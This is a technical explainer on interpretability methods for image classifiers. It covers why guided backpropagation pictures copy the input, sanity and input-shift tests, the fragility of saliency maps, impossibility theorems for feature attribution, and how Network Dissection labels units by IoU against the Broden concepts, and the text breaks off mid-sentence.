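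A small case shows why. Take a patch of two pixels with brightness 5 and 0, and four filters with weights (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The network has two copies of each filter, one with a class weight of +1 and one with −1. On this patch the filters (1, 1) and (1, −1) give 5, while the other two give −5, which the ReLU turns into 0. Each backward method adds up the filters that its ReLU rule lets through, multiplied by their class weights:

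| Method | Filters that get through | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Active filters, with either class weight | (0, 0) |
| Deconvolution | Filters with a positive class weight, active or not | (0, 0) |
| Guided backpropagation | Active filters with a positive class weight | (2, 0) |

The last sum has the same pattern as the patch, bright on the left and dark on the right. With truly random filters, the first two sums would be noise instead of exact zeros. Filters that respond to a patch resemble it on average, and guided backpropagation adds them without letting negative class weights cancel them. The overlapping patches then combine into a copy of the photograph, which would be much the same for any other class.

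Max-pooling makes deconvolution behave like guided backpropagation. It sends the signal back only to the strongest responses, which are nearly always positive, so inactive filters contribute nothing. This fits Springenberg and colleagues' finding that deconvolution needed pooling switches to produce sharp pictures. Small filters matter too, because reproducing a small patch takes fewer filters. Nie and colleagues found that a fully connected layer with 70,000 hidden units gave a worse picture than a convolutional layer with 64 filters.

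The argument is looser for trained weights, which aren't random. Trained filters screen out some patches, such as those without edges, so guided backpropagation redraws only the parts of the photograph that get through. Nie and colleagues also compared two values in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16 and found that their incoming weights had very similar distributions. They inferred that the backward signal from any value in that layer gives almost the same picture. This doesn't strictly follow, since two sets of weights can have the same distribution but be arranged differently.

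Their experiments on the trained VGG-16 are more convincing:

- For 10,000 ImageNet images, they drew pictures for two randomly chosen classes and measured the distance between them. It was much larger for gradient saliency than for deconvolution or guided backpropagation.
- They altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as "busby", a fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, and the other two pictures hardly changed.
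- They kept the trained convolutional layers but randomised the fully connected ones. The guided backpropagation picture looked almost the same as before, although the layers that turn features into class scores no longer worked.

All of this evidence concerns pictures that start from a class score. There is less evidence about pictures of single units, though Adebayo and colleagues mention a study by Mahendran and Vedaldi in which some backward methods distinguished poorly between neurons. The dog faces in Zeiler and Fergus's deconvolution pictures may therefore appear partly because the photographs contain dog faces.

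*When Explanations Lie* traces the problem to the altered backward rule. Methods that use the true gradient, or that treat the network as a black box, don't have this problem. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) similarly argues that a modified rule aligns the backward signal with the input image. This would explain why the pictures are easy to read, why they persist when the weights are randomised, and why they do well in tests that cover up the highlighted pixels. It also casts doubt on such tests, including the comparison with occlusion maps that Selvaraju and colleagues used to rank methods. Covering the conspicuous parts of a photograph probably makes most classifiers do worse, so a picture that merely copies those parts can score well.

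### Objections to the randomisation tests

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argued that the results of sanity checks depend on the task. If a digit is the only thing in an image, the correct map highlights the digit. An untrained network's map may highlight it too, because there is nothing else to highlight. The maps then look alike even if the method is sensitive to the network. ImageNet photographs, which often have one centred object, could cause the same problem.

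They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network's correct map had to differ from an untrained network's. In one, each image contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or circle. One network learned to classify the digit and another to identify the shape, if any, both with 99% accuracy. In another task, each image combined two small ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. The trained network got about 77% of these right. Its guided backpropagation maps highlighted only the espresso, while those of an untrained network highlighted both pictures. Plain gradient maps differed in the same way. On these tasks, guided backpropagation passed the test it had failed before, although the evidence is mainly example maps.

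Despite the apparent contradiction, this result may be consistent with that of Nie and colleagues, because Yona and Greenfeld changed the network, while Nie and colleagues mostly changed the class and kept the network fixed. Training on the espresso task can alter the convolutional filters so that they no longer pass on the baboon's features, and guided backpropagation would then leave the baboon out. It could still produce nearly the same image for every class. If both studies are right, the method gives some information about which features a network passes on but very little about which class they support, so it still fails to explain a predicted class.

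The outcome can also depend on how one measures similarity. In the original experiments on Inception v3, Adebayo and colleagues also used the structural similarity index, which compares local patterns of brightness. By that measure, Grad-CAM was among the least changed methods, close to guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, even though they judged that Grad-CAM passed their test and the other two failed.

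The test is still used. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to the maps of a transformer for image classification. The similarity was low overall, though higher by the ordinary (Pearson) correlation than by the rank correlation. The paper takes the low similarity as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". Passing the test can't show this, however, because the noise generator would have passed too.

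### Adding a constant to every image

The randomisation tests detect maps that don't change when they should. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) tested for the opposite problem, maps that change when they shouldn't, in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*. They trained a small network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, then made a second network that takes the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel. They adjusted the constants in the second network's first layer to cancel the shift. The two networks have identical weights and give identical outputs for corresponding images.

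For an input of one pixel, x, the first network might compute a score of 2x, so a pixel of 0.8 gives 1.6. The shift changes the pixel to −0.2, and the second network computes 2x + 2, which is again 1.6. The gradient is 2 in both networks, but gradient × input is 1.6 in the first and −0.4 in the second.

The experiment had the same result. Gradient saliency and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for both networks, but gradient × input did not. Integrated gradients gave identical maps with a black baseline but not with a baseline of zeros. CAM and Grad-CAM weren't tested, but they should also give identical maps because they use activations from later layers, which are the same in both networks.

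The failures may not be the methods' fault. Zero means black on the first scale and white on the second, so a baseline of zeros compares the digit with a black page in one network and a white page in the other, and the maps should differ. But a user who doesn't know the scale can't tell which comparison a map shows. Kindermans and colleagues also made the black baseline fail by adding a chequered pattern, instead of a constant, to every image. The pattern then appeared in the maps. Adding the same pattern to the baseline would fix this, but only if someone knows to do it.

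Guided backpropagation passes this test but fails the one that randomizes the network's weights, as expected if it mostly reconstructs the input photograph. Passing one test is therefore little evidence that a method will pass another.

### Small changes that move the map

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, altered photographs too slightly for a person to notice, keeping the predicted class the same while changing the map as much as possible. They used 512 ImageNet photographs that a network called SqueezeNet classified correctly, and tested gradient saliency, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a related method that also uses a reference image. If $I(x)$ is the map for a photograph $x$ and $D$ measures the difference between two maps, the search is for a change $\delta$ such that

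$$\max_{\delta} \; D\big(I(x),\, I(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{with} \quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon \quad \text{and the same predicted class}$$

The condition on $\delta$ means that no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$. Changes within $\epsilon$ = 8 moved the bright part of a map from a trailer truck to a cloud above it, and the network still predicted "trailer truck".

When every pixel value in an image was randomly raised or lowered by 8, less than 30% of the saliency map's 1,000 brightest pixels stayed among the brightest 1,000, on average, for all three methods. The overall shape of the maps didn't change much, however. Deliberately chosen changes altered the maps far more. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to manipulate.

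Suppose a network's score is the larger of two numbers, a for a dog's head and b for its tail. If a is 5.0 and b is 4.9, the gradient falls entirely on the head. If b rises to 5.1, the gradient falls entirely on the tail, though the score has risen only from 5.0 to 5.1. Real networks contain many such switches, and a photograph has so many pixels that tiny changes to each can together flip many of the switches.

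Ghorbani and colleagues didn't conclude that the methods were broken. Gradient saliency measures the network's sensitivity at one exact photograph, and it does so correctly both before and after the change. The sensitivity itself is fragile. A correct measurement still doesn't help a doctor who wants to know which part of a scan looked malignant, because two scans that look the same to the doctor can have very different maps. The airliner example from Selvaraju and colleagues was the reverse case, in which the prediction changed but the maps didn't.

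### An impossibility result

People often read a positive value in a map to mean that a brighter pixel would raise the score, and a zero to mean that the pixel doesn't matter. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for one family of methods neither reading is safe. The family has two defining properties:

- Completeness: the values for all pixels add up to the score for the photograph minus the score for the baseline (or the average score, if there are many baseline images).
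- Linearity: if the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each pixel, then a pixel's value depends only on its own function.

Integrated gradients has both properties. So does SHAP, a popular method that averages a pixel's effect over many combinations of the other pixels.

Suppose an image has a single pixel, with brightness 0.5, and the baseline is black. In network A, the score rises steadily from 0 at black to 5 at 0.5, and keeps rising. In network B, it rises from 0 at black to 6 at 0.4, then falls through 5 at 0.5 and keeps falling. Completeness requires the method to assign the pixel a value of 5 in both networks, even though brightening it would raise the score in A and lower it in B.

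The theorem makes this general. Suppose someone wants to use the pixel's value to tell two kinds of behaviour near the photograph apart, such as a rising score and a falling one. Let the sensitivity be the lowest probability of a right answer over all networks of the rising kind, and the specificity the lowest over all networks of the falling kind. Then for any complete and linear method, and any rule for reading its values,

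$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

A coin toss gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule can guarantee anything better than a coin toss.

The first assumption is that the baseline lies at least partly outside that neighbourhood, as a black image usually does. The second is that the possible networks are varied enough to include ones that behave a given way near the photograph but vary freely elsewhere, which is true of ReLU networks of reasonable size. It isn't true of linear models, for which most attribution methods give the right answer.

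The theorem doesn't apply to any of the saliency-map methods from 2009 to 2016. The methods that fail are newer ones, which researchers developed partly to overcome the gradient's weaknesses. Gradient saliency, deconvolution, guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM are exempt because they aren't complete. A class activation map does add up to the class score, but it divides a linear sum over grid positions, and that division is exact. Bilodeau and colleagues also proved that the gradient correctly detects whether a score is sensitive to a pixel, so long as the changes are small enough.

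The theorem also covers only the worst case, so the methods might still work on networks trained on real data, if those networks are regular enough. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of several datasets and tested how well the methods could tell whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. On simple tables of data, gradients sometimes did much better than guessing. On three sets of small images, every method, including plain gradients, did about as well as guessing. But the image test changed only single pixels, by up to 10% of their range, and a single pixel seldom matters much to an image classifier. The experiment doesn't resolve the easier question of whether a map can show that a whole lamp matters.

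They advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the network repeatedly on altered inputs, which is close to what Zeiler and Fergus did with their grey square. This can take a lot of computation. Under one set of assumptions, checking whether a network reacts to a watermark of just ten pixels takes about 20,000 runs.

### Evaluation in 2025 and 2026

Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) write in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that researchers still disagree about what a saliency map is for. Many common tests delete the highlighted pixels, or add them to an empty image, and track the probability of one class. Others check whether the highlights fall on the labelled object. Elisha and colleagues object that users often have a different question. Someone looking at a photograph of a husky may want to know why the network predicted "husky", why it predicted "husky" rather than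 "shih-tzu", or why it predicted a dog at all. Fur texture might be a good explanation for why the network chose "husky" over "shih-tzu" but a poor one for why it predicted a dog.

They sort explanations by whether each one concerns a single class or a contrast between two, and by whether the target is one class or a group such as dogs. Their scheme includes guided backpropagation as a popular way to explain why a network made its prediction, although Nie and colleagues had found eight years earlier that its pictures hardly depend on the class.

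Elisha and colleagues also propose four new measures and apply them to ten methods, four network architectures and three datasets. One of them scores maps that explain why the network chose class B over class A. It blacks out the brightest 10% of the map's pixels in the photograph, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and summarises the gap

$$p_A(x_\alpha) - p_B(x_\alpha)$$

over all the steps, where $x_\alpha$ is the photograph with a fraction $\alpha$ of its pixels blacked out and $p$ is the probability of a class. Suppose the network gives "husky" 0.8 and "shih-tzu" 0.1, a gap of −0.7. If blacking out the brightest pixels changes these to 0.3 and 0.4, the gap rises to +0.1, so the map has found pixels that separate the two breeds.

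The measure has the same weakness as the older deletion tests. A photograph with most of its pixels blacked out is unlike anything in the training set, so the probabilities may shift because the image is strange rather than because the evidence is gone. Elisha and colleagues repeated their measurements with blurring and random noise in place of black, and the trends held. This makes it less likely that the colour black was responsible for the trends, although blurred and noisy patches also make an image strange.

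## How does Network Dissection choose a region and attach a label?

Network Dissection takes the activation maps that a network already produces, marks where each unit is most active, and compares those places with regions that people have labelled as lamps, beds and so on. It needs neither gradients nor covered patches, because it doesn't measure effects on a class score. Four of its five authors had already worked on the 2014 study of scene classifiers, in which people made the comparison by eye.

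### The forerunner: workers name the units

In the 2014 study, Zhou and colleagues first tested which objects the scene classifier needed. They removed outlined objects from each photograph one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal least lowered the score for the correct category, until the network got the category wrong. The bed still remained in 87% of the bedroom photographs. Nobody had given the network any labels for beds, so the researchers looked for units that had learned to respond to objects.

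To show people what a unit responds to, they had to decide which part of each photograph to show. In theory, a pool5 value can draw on a square 195 pixels wide, which is most of the image. They measured the part that has a real influence by covering small patches, much as Zeiler and Fergus had done with their grey square:

1. From 200,000 images, choose those that activate the unit most.
2. Make about 5,000 copies of each image, each with a random patch of 11 × 11 pixels in a different place. Neighbouring places are 3 pixels apart.
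3. Run every copy through the network and record how much the unit's activation changes. This gives a map of the places that matter.
4. Shift each map so that the unit's strongest response is at the centre, and average the maps.

The table compares the theoretical and measured widths for the scene classifier, in pixels:

| Layer | In theory | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 19 | 17.8 ± 1.6 |
| pool2 | 67 | 37.4 ± 5.9 |
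| conv3 | 99 | 52.1 ± 10.6 |
| conv4 | 131 | 60.0 ± 13.7 |
| pool5 | 195 | 72.0 ± 20.0 |

In pool5, the measured receptive field has only about a seventh of the theoretical area. This agrees with the later analysis by Luo and colleagues, in which influence concentrates in the middle of the receptive field. But the measured field is an average over the images that activate a unit most strongly, so it may not fit any single image.

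The researchers then took the 60 images that activated each unit most, marked the active regions, and showed them to paid online workers. Each worker named the common theme, picked out the images that didn't fit it, and assigned the theme to one of six groups, from simple colours to whole scenes. To guard against careless answers, the researchers also required workers to reject three images with strongly negative scores. A unit's precision was the share of its 60 images that fitted the theme. About 60% of the units in each layer met the threshold of 75%, or 45 images.

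Six pool5 units responded to lamps, each to a different type, and 15 responded to buildings. Another 115 of the 256 units didn't seem to detect objects.

This method has two weaknesses. The workers saw only images that activated the unit strongly, so their answers couldn't show how many lamps the unit missed. The method also takes a lot of human work. The last convolutional layer of ResNet-152, a much deeper network, has 2,048 units, so the workers would have to judge over 120,000 images for that layer alone.

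### Broden, a collection of labelled images

Bau and colleagues replaced the workers' free descriptions with a fixed set of labelled images, so that a program could name the units of any network without further human help. They called it Broden, short for Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset. It combines five existing datasets, and *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), a review, gives its size as 63,305 images. The concepts fall into six categories:

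| Category | Concepts | Example | Average number of images per concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | street | 38 |
| Object | 584 | flower | 491 |
| Part | 234 | headboard | 854 |
| Material | 32 | metal | 1,703 |
| Texture | 47 | swirly | 140 |
| Colour | 11 | pink | 59,250 |

Bau and colleagues count 1,197 concepts in total, although the category counts add up to 1,376. They don't explain the difference, but some words may belong to more than one category.

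Each concept is an English word. To merge the labels of the five datasets, the researchers combined synonyms, ignored positions such as "left" and "top", and excluded 29 words that were too general, such as "machine" for a car. They kept only concepts with at least 10 images. One pixel can have several labels. For example, a black pixel labeled "left front cat leg" in its original dataset counts as "cat", "leg" and "black" in Broden.

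Most of the labels come with outlines, but scene and texture labels apply to the whole image. A highlight anywhere in a photograph labelled "street" therefore counts as covering the street, even if it covers only a parked car. *Net2Vec* (2018) used 1,189 of the concepts, of which 682 had outlines.

### From an activation map to a highlight

The program runs every Broden image through the network and collects all the activations of each unit. For unit $k$, it then finds the threshold $T_k$ that the activation $a_k$ exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images:

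$$P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$$

A conv5 unit with a 13 × 13 map produces about 10.7 million values over the whole dataset, and about 53,500 of them lie above the threshold, which is less than one position per photograph on average. But if the unit is strongly active in only one photograph out of twenty, its highlights can cover about 17 of the 169 positions in each of those photographs.

Each unit has its own threshold, so even units with generally low activations get highlights, as do units whose strongest responses have nothing in common. A highlight therefore shows only where a unit's activation is high relative to its other activations, not that the unit detects anything in particular.

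Next, the program stretches the activation map to the size of the labelled image by bilinear interpolation. If $S_k(x)$ is the stretched map for image $x$, the highlight $M_k(x)$ is the set of pixels where

$$S_k(x) \ge T_k$$

Suppose two neighbouring map values are 2 and 6, and the threshold is 5. Interpolation places the edge of the highlighted region three quarters of the way from the 2 to the 6, where the value reaches 5. This calculation does not test whether the pixels inside the edge influenced the unit more than those outside. The 2014 study marked regions using measured receptive fields, which took about 5,000 runs of the network per image. Network Dissection needs only one run per image, but it does not measure receptive fields.

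The exact outlines also depend on the software. CSAILVision's *NetDissect Lite*, a faster version of the code, can dissect the small network ResNet-18 in about 20 minutes. Its results differ slightly from the original's because it stretches the maps with a faster function.

### From a highlight to a label

The program now compares each unit's highlights with every concept. Let $L_c(x)$ be the set of pixels in image $x$ that have the label $c$, and let vertical bars stand for the number of pixels in a set. The score is an IoU over the whole dataset:

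$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The program adds up the intersection and union pixels over all images before it divides, which gives a different result from averaging the IoUs of single images. Suppose a 10-pixel highlight exactly matches a lamp in one photograph, and a 90-pixel highlight entirely misses a 90-pixel lamp in another. The two IoUs are 1 and 0, which average 0.5, but the combined score is 10/190, or 0.053. Large regions therefore count for more than small ones, and highlights in photographs without a lamp lower the score for "lamp".

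When Network Dissection scores a unit for an object such as "lamp", it uses only images with at least one object label, because a picture from the texture dataset might contain a lamp that nobody outlined. A unit's scores for "lamp" and for the texture "chequered" therefore come from different sets of images.

The concept with the highest IoU becomes the unit's concept label:

$$c_k^* = \arg\max_c \mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}$$

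If a unit's IoU with a concept exceeds 0.04, Bau and colleagues call the unit a detector for that concept. A unit can pass this threshold for several concepts. In GoogLeNet, for example, one unit responds to both horses and dogs, and another to both jets and white ellipsoids. Network Dissection labels each such unit with only the concept that has the highest IoU.

Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off from 0.04 changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. The exact value therefore matters little for comparing networks, which was their main purpose, but it matters more for deciding whether a particular unit detects lamps.

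### What an IoU above 0.04 means

Suppose a unit's highlights cover 500 pixels, a concept covers 2,000, and 150 pixels belong to both. Together, the two regions cover 500 + 2,000 − 150 = 2,350 pixels, so the IoU is 150/2,350 = 0.064. The unit counts as a detector, even though only 30% of the highlighted area lies on the concept and only 7.5% of the concept is highlighted.

If $p$ is the share of the highlighted area that lies on the concept and $r$ is the share of the concept that lies inside the highlights, then

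$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{1}{\frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{r} - 1}$$

Very different units can therefore have the same score:

| Share of the highlighted area on the concept | Share of the concept inside the highlights | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 0.05 |
| 9.5% | 9.5% | 0.05 |
| 5% | 100% | 0.05 |

The unit in the top row highlights only lamps, but it covers just a small part of the total lamp area. The unit in the bottom row highlights every lamp pixel, but 95% of the area it highlights is something else. Both units get the label "lamp" if no other concept scores higher.

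The size of the concept also limits the score. *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, a workshop version of the paper, describes the highlights as a fixed 0.5% of all pixels in the dataset. Out of a million pixels, that is 5,000. If a concept covers 10% of the pixels, or 100,000, the best possible unit places all its highlights inside the concept. Its IoU is then 5,000/100,000 = 0.05, barely above the cut-off. In general, if the highlights cover a share $m$ of the pixels and the concept a share $q$, then

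$$\mathrm{IoU} \le \frac{\min(m, q)}{\max(m, q)}$$

With $m$ at 0.5%, no unit can be a detector for a concept that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels, however accurate its highlights are. The same goes for a concept that covers less than 0.02%, because the unit has to highlight 0.5% of the pixels anyway and nearly all of them must lie elsewhere. (These limits are approximate. The score leaves out some images, and the highlighted share of the remaining ones can be higher or lower than 0.5%.)

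Colours show the effect clearly. Every pixel in Broden has one of eleven colour names, so the average colour covers about 9% of the pixels, and even a perfect unit for such a colour could score only about 0.055. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, an extended account of the method by Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), reports that looser activation thresholds gave more units general labels such as colours. This is probably partly because looser thresholds enlarge the highlights, which raises the limit.

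Scores vary widely. Bau and colleagues list a "train" unit in ResNet-152 with an IoU of 0.293 and one in VGG-16 with 0.058. Even the ResNet-152 unit must have missed much of the total train area, highlighted a lot of other things, or both. In a 2015 test on bird photographs, Zhou and colleagues counted a box as correct only if its IoU was at least 0.5. That standard would be unfair here, since a dissection highlight marks the peak of a unit's response rather than the whole object.

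### Is IoU a good way to score a label?

Despite these limits, IoU has performed fairly well compared with other measures. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 measures of how well a label fits a unit. One test removed half of a concept's labels at random, and another added about as many false labels as there were true ones. A good measure should give a lower score in both cases. IoU was one of five that passed both tests.

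The workers' precision amounts to the share of strongly activating images that contain the concept, a measure that failed the second test. (Oikarinen and colleagues call it "recall" because they treat the label as a prediction of the unit's activity.) They illustrate the problem with six images, showing two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a unit that responds only to the pets, the dogs and the cat. The label "animal" fits all three images that activate the unit, so it gets a perfect score of 1, the same as "pet". IoU gives "pet" a 1 but "animal" only 0.5, because the other three animals don't activate the unit.

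A measure can pass both tests without being the best one. Oikarinen and colleagues also used units whose concepts they knew, such as the class outputs in a network's last layer, and checked how consistently each measure ranked correct labels above incorrect ones. IoU scored 0.81 and the correlation between a unit's activations and the concept's labels scored 0.88, where 1 is perfect. They suggest that IoU loses information because it turns every activation into a yes or a no. An activation just above the threshold counts as much as one ten times higher.

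### What changed in 2020

The 2020 version of the method, by Bau and colleagues, kept the IoU score and the cut-off of 0.04 but changed most of what goes into them:

| | 2017 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of positions above the activation threshold | 0.5% | 1% |
| Source of the concept regions | Mostly human outlines | A segmentation model |
| Number of concepts | 1,197 | 1,825 |

A segmentation model is a network that labels every pixel in an image. *Unified Perceptual Parsing for Scene Understanding* (2018) describes the one that Bau and colleagues used, which recognises objects, parts and materials. According to *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Network*, the project's web page, the model let them test a network on the kind of images it was trained on and dissect networks that generate images. A segmentation model can mark the objects in a newly generated image even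 though nobody has outlined them.

Much of the larger vocabulary comes from splitting objects into halves. The model recognises 335 object classes, and Bau and colleagues added the top, bottom, left and right half of each as a separate part. That would account for 1,340 of the 1,452 parts. The concepts no longer include scenes or textures, so a unit can't get the label "chequered".

The disadvantage is that the model makes mistakes, with an average IoU of 23.4% for objects, 28.8% for parts and 54.2% for materials. A unit's score therefore measures its agreement with another network rather than with human labels. If both networks mistake the same round object for a lamp, the unit's score goes up.

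The new activation threshold also makes the cut-off easier to reach for common concepts. With 1% of pixels highlighted, a concept that covers 10% of all pixels can reach an IoU of at most 0.10, compared with 0.05 under the old threshold. Detector counts from 2017 and 2020 are therefore not directly comparable, even for the same network.

### Which layers and networks have detectors?

In AlexNet, colours and textures dominate the early layers, and objects become common later. The extended account by Zhou and colleagues gives the numbers for the units of the scene classifier that human raters could interpret, sorted by the type of description:

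| Type | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| Total | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |

The 2020 version gave similar results for a VGG-16 scene classifier. The last convolutional layer, conv5_3, had units that matched 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, the units matched fewer object classes (28) but slightly more parts (25).

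To compare whole networks, Bau and colleagues counted the different concepts that had at least one detector in the last convolutional layer. They called this the number of "unique detectors", so six units that detect lamps count as one. ResNet-152 had the most, followed by VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Training on scenes generally produced more unique detectors than training on ImageNet, perhaps because a scene contains many objects. An AlexNet with random weights had the fewest.

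They also tested whether single units are the right thing to label. A layer's information doesn't have to be divided up by unit. Suppose one unit responds to beds and another to lamps, with activations $b$ and $l$. Two new units could compute

$$\frac{b + l}{\sqrt{2}} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{l - b}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The next layer could still recover $b$ and $l$, so no information is lost. But the first new unit responds to both beds and lamps, so neither word describes it well. Bau and colleagues applied a random mixture of this kind, called a rotation, to all 256 conv5 units of the scene classifier. The number of unique detectors fell by 80%, even though the rotated layer can support the same classifications.

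This is good evidence that the labels reflect something about the trained units. The program picks the best match from 1,197 concepts for every unit, so some labels might match by chance. If most did, the rotated units should have matched about as many concepts as the originals.

### Biases that the authors acknowledge

The extended account lists five possible biases:

- **Missing concepts.** A unit can't get a label that isn't in Broden. The authors' example is a unit for the corner of a room. *CoSy* (2024), a later paper on evaluating such labels, likewise notes that the method needs images with pixel-level labels and can name only the concepts in that dataset.
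- **Very specific units.** A unit might respond only to the legs of wooden stools. If those legs make up 3% of all the chair pixels in the dataset, the unit's IoU with "chair" can't exceed 0.03. It would fail to count as a detector, even if it never made a mistake.
- **Groups of units.** Several units may represent a concept together, but the method scores each one alone. "Net2Vec" instead learns how much weight to give each unit in a layer, and can compare the combination with the best single unit.
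- **Misaligned highlights.** The program assumes that a unit responds to the centre of its receptive field. If the unit actually responds to something off-centre, the highlight can be a few pixels out of place. For small regions this matters a great deal. Moving a 10 × 10 highlight three pixels to the side of a matching 10 × 10 object lowers the IoU from 1 to 0.54.
- **Large networks.** A layer with more units has more chances to match different concepts. ResNet-152 has four times as many units in its last convolutional layer as VGG-16. When Zhou and colleagues divided the number of unique detectors by the number of units, VGG came first instead. Tripling the conv5 units of an AlexNet from 256 to 768, with average pooling in place of its fully connected layers, also produced many more unique detectors, while its accuracy at recognising scenes changed by only about half a percentage point.

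## What differs when both kinds of picture explain the same image?

The contrast that Bau and colleagues drew in 2020, between where a network looks and what it is looking for, is still in use: *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) makes a similar one. But it describes the usual applications of the methods better than the methods themselves. A dissection highlight also gives a location. The "what" comes from the concept label, which depends on the whole Broden collection and not on the photograph being explained. And Zeiler and Fergus designed deconvolution to show what a unit responds to, although the viewer has to supply the word. The table compares the methods in more detail, each in its most common use:

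| | Gradient saliency | Deconvolution | CAM | Grad-CAM | Network Dissection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it explains | A class score for one image | One activation of one unit | A class score for one image | A class score for one image | One unit across a dataset |
| Does the picture depend on the class? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does it use layers after the unit's layer? | Yes, all layers up to the score | No | Yes, the output weights | Yes, through gradients | No |
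| Does it need labelled images? | No | No | Only to retrain a modified network | No | Not for the highlight, but yes for the word |
| Resolution | One value per pixel | Pixels within the receptive field | The grid of the last activation maps | The grid of the chosen layer | The grid of the chosen layer |
| Output | Pixels | Pixels | Pixels | Pixels | Pixels and a word |

Grad-CAM and Network Dissection can work at the same resolution. Both can start from the 14 × 14 activation maps in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, and both stretch the result to the size of the photograph. Grad-CAM weights all 512 maps and adds them together, whereas dissection applies a threshold to a single map.

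Dissection ignores the layers after conv5, so randomising their weights would leave every conv5 highlight and concept label unchanged. In the randomisation tests, this would count as a serious fault in an explanation of a class, but it is the correct result for a description of a conv5 unit.

### A strong activation is not strong evidence

Suppose a bedroom photograph has a window at the top and a pillow at the bottom, and the last convolutional layer has two units, each with a 2 × 2 activation map. Unit A responds to windows, with a "bedroom" weight of 0.1 and an activation threshold of 5. Unit B responds to pillows, with a "bedroom" weight of 2 and an activation threshold of 3.

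| Position | Unit A | Unit B | Dissection highlight | Class activation map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 8 | 0 | Unit A | 0.8 |
| Top right | 6 | 0 | Unit A | 0.6 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 1 | None | 2 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 2 | None | 4 |
| Total | 14 | 3 | | 7.4 |

Both pictures are correct. Dissection highlights the window because unit A is unusually active there compared with its activity on other photographs, but unit A supplies only 1.4 of the bedroom score of 7.4. The class activation map peaks on the pillow because unit B supplies the other 6. Unit B gets no highlight from dissection because its highest value in this image is below the level it reaches on other photographs.

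Comparing unit A's activation of 8 directly with unit B's 2 would also be a mistake, because each unit's scale is arbitrary. If we multiplied unit A's incoming weights (and its constant, if it has one) by 10 and divided its class weights by 10, the network would give every image the same scores as before. Unit A's activations would become 80 and 60, its threshold 50 and its bedroom weight 0.01, but the highlight and the class activation map would not change.

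The two pictures can also match. If the weights for "office" are 0.5 for unit A and 0 for unit B, the office map is 4 and 3 in the top row and zero below, so it peaks on the window, where the highlight is. If unit A's weight for another class is negative, its activation on the same highlighted window lowers that class's score.

One way to combine the two kinds of picture is to rank individual units by their contribution to the score. Zhou and colleagues did this for a classifier whose score is a weighted sum of unit totals. They multiplied each unit's total by its class weight, picked the units with the largest products, and marked where each one was most active. In the example, this method would rank unit B first and mark the pillow. The marked regions look like dissection highlights, but their threshold comes from the single photograph rather than the whole dataset.

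*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) extends the idea to networks with more complicated final layers. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a prediction's score backwards through the network and gives every pixel and every channel a share of it. The extension restricts this pass to one chosen channel, so the map shows which pixels matter to the prediction through that channel. The channel's meaning still has to come from another source.

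### What a rotation does to the labels

Using any of these unit-level pictures assumes that a single unit is a sensible thing to explain. When Bau and colleagues introduced Network Dissection, the default assumption was that it wasn't. Szegedy and colleagues had found that random mixtures of units looked just as meaningful as single units. On that view, almost any direction in a layer's activation space would match some concept. The alternative is that few directions match concepts, and that training aligns those directions with individual units.

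Randomly rotating AlexNet's conv5 reduced the number of unique detectors by 80%, which supports this alternative. The rotation is a matrix $Q$ that multiplies the list of 256 activations at each grid position and preserves all distances between lists.

The number of detectors fell as the rotation increased. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and the other on ImageNet. Both networks lost detectors, and the scene network, which had more to begin with, lost more.

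They also found a possible reason for the earlier result of Szegedy and colleagues, who had judged directions by their top images. Top images can make a poor detector look good. For some concepts, such as heads, the images that most strongly activated a mixture looked very consistent, but the mixture's IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single unit.

To make the same predictions as before, the later layers only have to undo the rotation first. If $f(x)$ stands for the conv5 activations and $g$ for the rest of the network, the rotated activations are $r = Qf(x)$, and the rest of the new network is

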